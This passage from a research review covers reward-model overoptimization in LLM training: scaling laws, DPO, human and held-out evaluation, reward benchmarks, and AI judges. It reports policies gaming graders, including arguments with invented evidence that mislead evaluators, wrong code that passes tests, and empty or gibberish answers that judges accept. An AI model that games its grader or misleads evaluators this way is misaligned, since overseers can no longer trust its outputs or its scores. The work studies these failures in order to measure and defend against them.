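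Halving β in the best-of-n example would double the best gain, from one standard deviation to two, and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. A developer would then have to draw about 24 million samples per prompt to reach the peak. But the formula predicts that the gold score will eventually fall as long as β is above zero, so under this law a larger proxy only delays the failure. This is evidence against the fixed-grader claim and for the limited claim.

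With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss at 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for guessing. The proxies needed more information rather than more training steps. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and clearly better gold scores. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

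In briefer experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's, and that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. Under simplifying assumptions, their law implies that regularly retraining the reward model would raise the final gold score.

### The same hump in other kinds of training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train on preferences without building a separate reward model. They adjust the policy to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The trained policy still implies a reward model, which scores each answer in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Because there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that these methods avoid overoptimization.

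In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by how often GPT-4, in place of a gold model, preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Policies with a weak penalty often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

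Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose the data contain two answers to a prompt, and annotators preferred each of them once. DPO's loss is at its minimum if the policy gives each answer half the time. It is equally low if the policy almost always gives a third answer that appears in no comparison, as long as the first two stay equally improbable. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the third answer, however bad it is. In a small artificial environment where the researchers could track the probability of every possible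 sequence, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the training data.

A similar curve appears when the grader is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240, then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

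However, an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other shapes that Khalaf and colleagues derived for methods such as best-of-n: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau when they trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps with a KL penalty and measured quality by averaging two gold models. The gold score fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a larger fall. For the limited-optimization claim, a plateau is a mild failure, since the extra training wastes effort but does little damage to the average answer.

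### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities in this formula sets the limit. With little optimization, K is smaller, so more optimization helps. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization does not help unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

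Their theory starts from a simplified world with a very large stock of possible answers. Each answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a random share p of these answers suitable, and the policy has to choose one of them. It knows the results of M comparisons, but nobody knew which prompts would come up when choosing the pairs to compare. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

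σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately, and the limit from K rests on how rare excellent answers are. The starting policy has no information about rewards, so the chance that it gives an answer t standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). A policy that regularly gives such answers has to make them about e^(t²/2) times more probable, which requires t²/2 nats. With K nats, the gain is therefore at most √(2K) standard deviations. This limit is a straight line in Gao and colleagues' d, which explains why their curves start out nearly straight when plotted against d.

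M limits the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of them is on average no better than choosing at random. Even if the quality of every compared answer were known exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum of that many draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

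If p is one in a thousand and M is 300,000, about 600 of the compared answers suit a typical prompt. The bound is then 3.6 standard deviations, and the number of comparisons becomes the tighter limit at about 6.4 nats. Increasing M a hundredfold, to 30 million, raises the bound only to 4.7 standard deviations.

To show that this bound is not far too generous, Aouad and colleagues also give a strategy that comes close to it. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. It has only about p√(2M) suitable answers to choose from, but the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M the gain is smaller than the bound by no more than a factor of about √2. The same strategy works with noisy labels if the answers are ranked by how many comparisons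 they win.

For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, the theory gives the rule of thumb that the useful number of samples grows in proportion to something between √M and M, where M is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify choosing among ten to a hundred times as many samples.

This theory explains the rise and the levelling off, but not a fall. In the proof, the proxy gives every answer its expected reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score and the policy has no reason to seek it out. Real reward models extrapolate, and sometimes give very high scores to answers unlike any in their data. The theory also rules out useful extrapolation, because it assumes independent rewards, as Marklund and colleagues' first theorem does. A reward model that generalizes well could exceed this bound, so experiments are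 needed to test whether the law describes real reward models.

### Testing the law on real reward models

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, as their gold model. They took 1,000 user prompts from LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and paired them to give 300 pairs per prompt. Labeling these pairs with the gold model's preferences gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on ten different amounts of this data, starting at 600 comparisons. To test each proxy, they used it to select one of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n.

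They then fitted the curve a + b√log M to these peaks and compared it with three alternatives with the same number of free coefficients. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of their ten settings. Reweighting, described below, is a second way of using the proxy.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
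| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy the two fit about equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. Aouad and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for √log M with exact labels and the two larger proxies. The noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, also worsened the fit, to between 0.947 and 0.963 in the settings they report. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data is needed to average out the noise.

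The log M and √log M curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise in between. From 600 to a billion comparisons, log M predicts a rise 2.3 times as large as the one observed, and √log M predicts one 2.0 times as large. The difference matters little for most practical purposes, since both curves imply slowly diminishing returns from extra comparisons of this kind.

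How slowly the gain grows depends on the constant a. If a is zero, the gain is b√log M. Doubling it gives 2b√log M = b√log(M⁴), which takes the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 would need a trillion. If the gain were instead proportional to log M, doubling it would take only the square, or a million. The fourth-power rule comes from the simplified theory and is not a measured result. The fitted curves include a constant, and a negative one greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If a were −1.5 times b, for example, going from 1,000 comparisons to about 1.3 million would double the gain.

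Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to training. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers a thousand. Their curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They also used the gold score to find each peak, so the gains are what a developer would get by knowing exactly when to stop optimizing.

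Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they used a method that weights high-scoring answers more heavily within the same pool of 8,192, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Unlike reinforcement learning, both methods can use only answers sampled from the starting policy. The researchers name policy training and human preferences as the natural next tests.

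### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model is usually a reward model trained on human choices, and it makes errors too. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model predicted the preferred answer in 75.2% of validation comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it was right 79% of the time. Both accuracies were measured on answers like those in the gold model's training data. After heavy optimization, the policy's answers differ more from that data, and the gold model may be less accurate on them.

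Raychev and colleagues found that in one configuration the gold model rated a policy's stories highly, although 94% of them began with the same line. A gold model that judges two stories at a time can't penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts. Raychev and colleagues also used another, larger Qwen model to check one of their main results, about which training method gave better stories. It agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm or refute the result.

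The experiment can't detect a mistake that the proxy and the gold model share. For example, if both overrate confident answers, the policy becomes more confident, both scores rise, and the experimenter records a real improvement where people would have seen overoptimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to real training because reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. Raychev and colleagues took the policy, the proxies and the gold model from the Qwen3 family.

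Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by averaging gold models built on two different families, Qwen and Llama. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, and they agreed on 91% of a set of test pairs. Two judges from Google's Gemma family agreed with their average on 85% and 86% of the pairs. The gold models may agree so often partly because they were trained similarly, since both belong to the same series of reward models. Wang and colleagues also found that proxies favoured answers from policies of their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. Neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning widened this advantage, so in their experiment using a proxy and policy from the same family added a fixed bias but did not make the proxy easier to exploit.

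Errors in the gold model can also make overoptimization look worse than it is. Once the policy writes unusual answers, the gold model may give low scores to some that people would have liked. We therefore can't say in general whether these experiments understate or overstate the problem. Rafailov and colleagues' result helps somewhat, because they measured quality with GPT-4, whose labels were not used to train their policies, and still found that it rose and then fell.

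The design also leaves out human error. Gao and colleagues' labels never contradicted the gold score. Aouad and colleagues added random noise, which averages out over many comparisons, but people also make systematic mistakes that more data would only reinforce. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to satisfy human raters by placing itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that imitated those raters perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it omits this source of overoptimization.

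An average gold score also reflects only the prompts in the test set. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Ordinary test prompts rarely include questions about nonexistent things, so the average gold score stayed flat and didn't show how differently the two proxies had changed the policies' behavior.

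None of these experiments covers adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the grader. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their trends to this case. Four years later, Wang and colleagues' policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a search for the tactics that raised their proxy scores found lists, summaries and disclaimers, but no text addressed to the grader. Gao and colleagues think that manipulation might appear abruptly, in which case a smooth curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict it.

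## Tests against human judgement and held-out accuracy

OpenAI researchers studying summaries had already seen the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model two years later, and they saw it with people judging the answers. But people make mistakes too, and a policy can learn to win their approval without giving better answers.

### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They used PPO to train several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model. Paid labelers compared the policies' summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

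Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, so labelers tended to prefer the policies it rated lower. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250, which best-of-n sampling would need about 10^109 samples per prompt to match.

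This refutes the fixed-grader claim for one early reward model, but the same project shows how useful limited optimization can be. Labelers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Part of such gains comes from longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

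The project's later reward models did well on static tests. The reward model for the largest policy had never trained on summaries of news articles, but it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between them, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But when an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A reward model with near-human average accuracy can therefore still have a bias that a policy could exploit by writing more.

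Accuracy also depends on which policy wrote the answers. ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Nobody had trained those policies to raise their ROUGE scores, so the drop came from the change in the summaries. The learned reward models did better on these summaries, agreeing with labelers 62% of the time.

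### A second reward model as the judge

Collecting human ratings throughout a training run is slow and expensive. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward for training the policy, and the other only scored the policy's answers. They repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

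The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against the smaller ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

Like a gold model, the held-out model can't detect errors it shares with the model used in training. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors may be correlated, which seems likely, since both learned from the same group of crowdworkers. The divergence is therefore good evidence of overoptimization, but the earlier agreement is only weak evidence that the answers were getting better.

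Bai and colleagues also looked at how the reward model's accuracy varies with the quality of the answers. When they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that their scores lie closer together. Training moves a policy's answers into this range, so the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy improves, even if the policy does not exploit its errors. This was one reason they later collected new comparisons every week.

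On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their reward models chose the better answer 86% of the time, while the average person in another team's study managed 75%. But the models made a few very confident mistakes, all on comparisons between an honest admission of ignorance and a polished answer with subtle errors. In the worst case, they strongly preferred a wrong answer to a question about how American presidential elections work. That answer explained the Electoral College fluently but said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The other answer was an admission of ignorance and a suggestion to use Google.

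Anthropic researchers wrote this answer themselves, and the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so the example doesn't prove that a policy would find such answers. Bai and colleagues saw cruder overoptimization in their own policies. Many early ones recommended therapy at any sign of unhappiness. Developers can notice that by reading a few conversations, but they could much more easily miss a well-written answer that gives the wrong number of electors.

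### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF makes people approve more wrong answers. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a policy reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, the policy writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for that problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

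For the questions, the researchers trained a version of Llama-2-7B with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and a general one trained on users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

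The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers to the questions and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten and could write tests and run the code. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and never saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

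In all three settings, correctness barely rose after training. Approval rose much more, and people's verdicts became less accurate.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
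| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each question had just one wrong option, so the policy defended the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

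A control experiment suggests that the reward caused this result. When the researchers trained policies on actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. A few gullible evaluators probably did not cause the result either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators in each setting made more errors after the policies were trained on the original reward.

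The question-answering result is weaker evidence about careful human judgement. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument. Even before training, their error rate was above 40% on a choice between two options, where guessing gives 50%. Unless the researchers worked around Llama 2's usual limit of 4,096 tokens, the policy couldn't read an average passage in full either. Without the relevant paragraph, it would have had little chance to become more accurate, but it could still have learned to sound convincing.

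The evaluators in the programming experiment had more time and could run the code, so the result is better evidence about people. But the reward was a coded test, which makes the result worse evidence about reward models. Wen and colleagues also compared only the points before and after training, so their results don't show whether approval would eventually fall, as it did in the summarization study. They didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time they had.

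### Human labels as a proxy

If people approve wrong answers, a reward model can predict their approval perfectly and still reward errors. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and people approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the policy learns to argue so persuasively that people approve 65% of its wrong answers, the approval rate rises to 72.5% with no gain in accuracy. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the policy would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Many policies will learn to argue more persuasively more easily than they will learn to be that much more accurate.

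Liu and colleagues say that human feedback is noisy and subjective, and that it varies between annotators. More labels would average out the noise, but not a shared bias toward confident prose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that training exploits features that reliably won annotators' approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

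Errors therefore arise when people's verdicts differ from the true reward and when the reward model differs from people's verdicts. Stiennon and colleagues could detect only the second kind, since labelers' preferences were their standard. Wen and colleagues could detect both because they had better answers to compare with. For QuALITY, these came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so more careful people could have corrected many of the errors in the study. If nobody could check the work carefully, as with a long research plan, an experimenter would see approval rise but couldn't tell whether quality had risen too.

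Better labels may narrow the gap, but Wen and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. The evaluators whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet the false-positive rate rose by 24 points, about as much as with the votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the coding model's internal activity, but their method was little better than guessing. A similar method works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

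### Fixed sets of answers

Most developers choose a reward model with a simpler test, which measures how often the model picks the right answer from a fixed set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the standard tests of this kind, and researchers still use it, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier tests.

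For five of the areas, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth area includes requests with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Here a reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise training might teach a policy to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it teaches it to prefer right answers to wrong ones. The final score is the average over the six areas.

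The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Some of the labels are uncertain. In the factuality category, which makes up a quarter of the prompts, answers were labelled accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed, and people checked only a sample.

These scores predict the results of best-of-n quite well. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of its picks. But best-of-16 is light optimization, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' policies and the most heavily optimized ones in Gao and colleagues' experiments reached much larger divergences, and the correlation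 doesn't show which reward models would fail under that much optimization.

RewardBench 2 scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy against 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. A higher benchmark score predicted a better policy only among the weakest reward models. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

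Some reward models with top scores hardly helped the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, even though both belonged to the wider Llama family. Using different prompts to train the reward model and the policy also hurt, though less. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly linked to reinforcement learning results, and they advise developers to copy the method behind a good reward model instead of using the model itself. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that reward models also favour policies of their own family, so a shared origin can make a reward model more useful for training a policy but biased when evaluating it.

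*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-n, search or reinforcement learning, and that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes. In one experiment with AI judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge more often.

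### Why accurate reward models can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy doesn't determine how well training goes. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough among the answers the policy gives. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy.

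Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of two answers, and the reward model scores the better one 0.501 and the worse one 0.500. It gives −1 to a terrible third answer that the policy almost never gives. Its ranking is perfect, but the policy learns almost nothing, because the two answers it samples earn nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

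(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. For example, a reward model might give one good answer out of 1,000 a high score and rank the other 999 in reverse order, with scores close together. It would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, those that include the good answer. But if the policy gives that answer reasonably often, training quickly makes it more common, and the true reward rises. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. In experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers found the same relationship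 between variance and speed. In some cases, training on a high-variance proxy gave better results than training on the true reward.

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no reward model is best for training all policies. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' results depended on the policy's origin. However, slow learning is a different problem from overoptimization. A reward model with low variance barely changes the policy, whereas one with high variance and low accuracy can quickly make it worse. Good results from a short training run may therefore show that a policy learns quickly from a reward model, without showing that the reward model would stay accurate in a longer run.

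### What high accuracy allows developers to conclude

High held-out accuracy is a good reason to expect light optimization to improve the policy, provided that the labels are right and the test answers resemble the policy's own. Developers can also use it to reject poor reward models before they spend money on training. They can't use it to determine how far the training can safely go, because accuracy depends on the answers tested as well as the reward model, and the policy's answers change during training.

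In Gans's example with three possible answers, the reward model correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy. Once heavy optimization has left the policy with only its best and worst answers, the same reward model ranks every pair of different answers wrongly.

A larger test of the same kind would not easily catch the problem, because it measures average accuracy, while optimization favors the rare answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose developers draw 1,865 answers at random from the starting policy, as many as RewardBench 2 has prompts, and find no bad answer with an inflated score. At the usual 95% confidence level, such answers could still make up as much as one in 620 of the policy's output. At that rate, if they outscored all other answers, best-of-16 would pick one for about 2.5% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for about 80%. To rule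 out failures under best-of-60,000, the strongest selection that Gao and colleagues tried, developers would have to check millions of answers by hand.

Researchers can learn more by retesting the reward model on the current policy's answers, using labels from people who have had time to check the answers. This would measure accuracy on the answers that training now rewards, though the result would go out of date as further training changed them.

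## Experiments that train policies against AI judges

Checking a policy's answers takes people a long time, so developers often have another language model do it. An AI judge can grade every answer in a training run, but some policies learn to give empty answers that the judge accepts. Researchers have begun to work out which of a judge's flaws a policy will find first, and whether judges that reason before grading are harder to fool.

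### Where coded tests fall short

A coded test needs a known answer or a precise specification. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models for reasoning that many tasks have neither, or have answers that are expensive to obtain. A coded test can't determine whether advice is sensible, for example, but a language model with grading instructions can at least rate it.

Coded tests can be too strict even in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested programs that compare a policy's final answer with a reference answer. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they also rejected about 14% of right answers, for example because "180 minutes" doesn't match "3 hours". They rejected right answers more often when the policy was stronger. When Huang and colleagues had a small AI judge re-examine the rejected answers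 during training, the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, so a flawed judge can still be a useful source of reward.

### How GRPO turns grades into updates

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and the judge grades each one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

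advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. GRPO clips each update, so raising a token's probability by more than about 20% to 30% brings no further benefit. Developers can also add a KL penalty.

GRPO gives an accepted answer the largest boost when the judge rejects most of the others in its group. Suppose the judge gives each of eight answers a 1 or a 0. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of 2.47 and the other seven have −0.35 each. If it accepts seven, each of those has an advantage of only 0.35. If all eight get the same grade, the policy learns nothing from the group. The policy can therefore learn to give empty answers if the judge accepts them more often than its honest attempts at the same problem,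 even if the judge rejects some of them.

### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than a phrase that typically opens a solution. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer in its prompt and only needed to check whether the policy's answer matched.

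Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers to questions from five datasets. Some of the answers were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were a short opening with no solution after it. The table compares six general-purpose models' false-positive rates on these answers with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate on empty answers | Highest rate for one answer and dataset |
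|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The accuracies are within seven points of each other, but the average false-positive rates differ by a factor of 13. Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and good accuracy, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

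Having the judge reason step by step five times and taking the majority vote lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the two answers, helped much more. On grade-school mathematics, the larger model's rate fell from 88% to zero. This works only if the judge doesn't need the question, and on open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

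Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of empty or formulaic answer, including random characters, bare claims to be correct and text written as an instruction to the judge. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted only 1.2% of these answers on average. Different prompts may explain much of the contrast with Zhao and colleagues' result, since Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for such judges omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate measured with one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for the same judge with a different prompt.

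Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to check mathematical answers. Among answers that the coded test had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then used the judge to reward a policy during training. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward rose sharply, while the quality of its answers, as graded by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols and long runs of gibberish.

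The original judge was less accurate and accepted more than 20% of several kinds of empty answer in the static test, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their 7-billion-parameter policy wasn't strong enough to find these flaws. Another judge, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each kind of answer they highlight. When they trained a policy against this judge, the judge's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

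### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, look at how often the policy gives each kind of answer in the first place. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy gives the relevant answer and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such acceptances per training step the flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × judge's false-positive rate

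Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. One kind of empty answer makes up 1% of these, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3. A second kind makes up 4%, and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, for an exposure of 4.1. A third makes up 6%, and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, for an exposure of 1.5. Lyu and colleagues would predict that the policy exploits the second kind first, even though the judge accepts the first at a higher rate and the policy writes the third more often.

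They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge supplied the only reward, and a coded checker hidden from the policy recorded whether each answer was right. They looked for 14 kinds of empty answer, the 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues.

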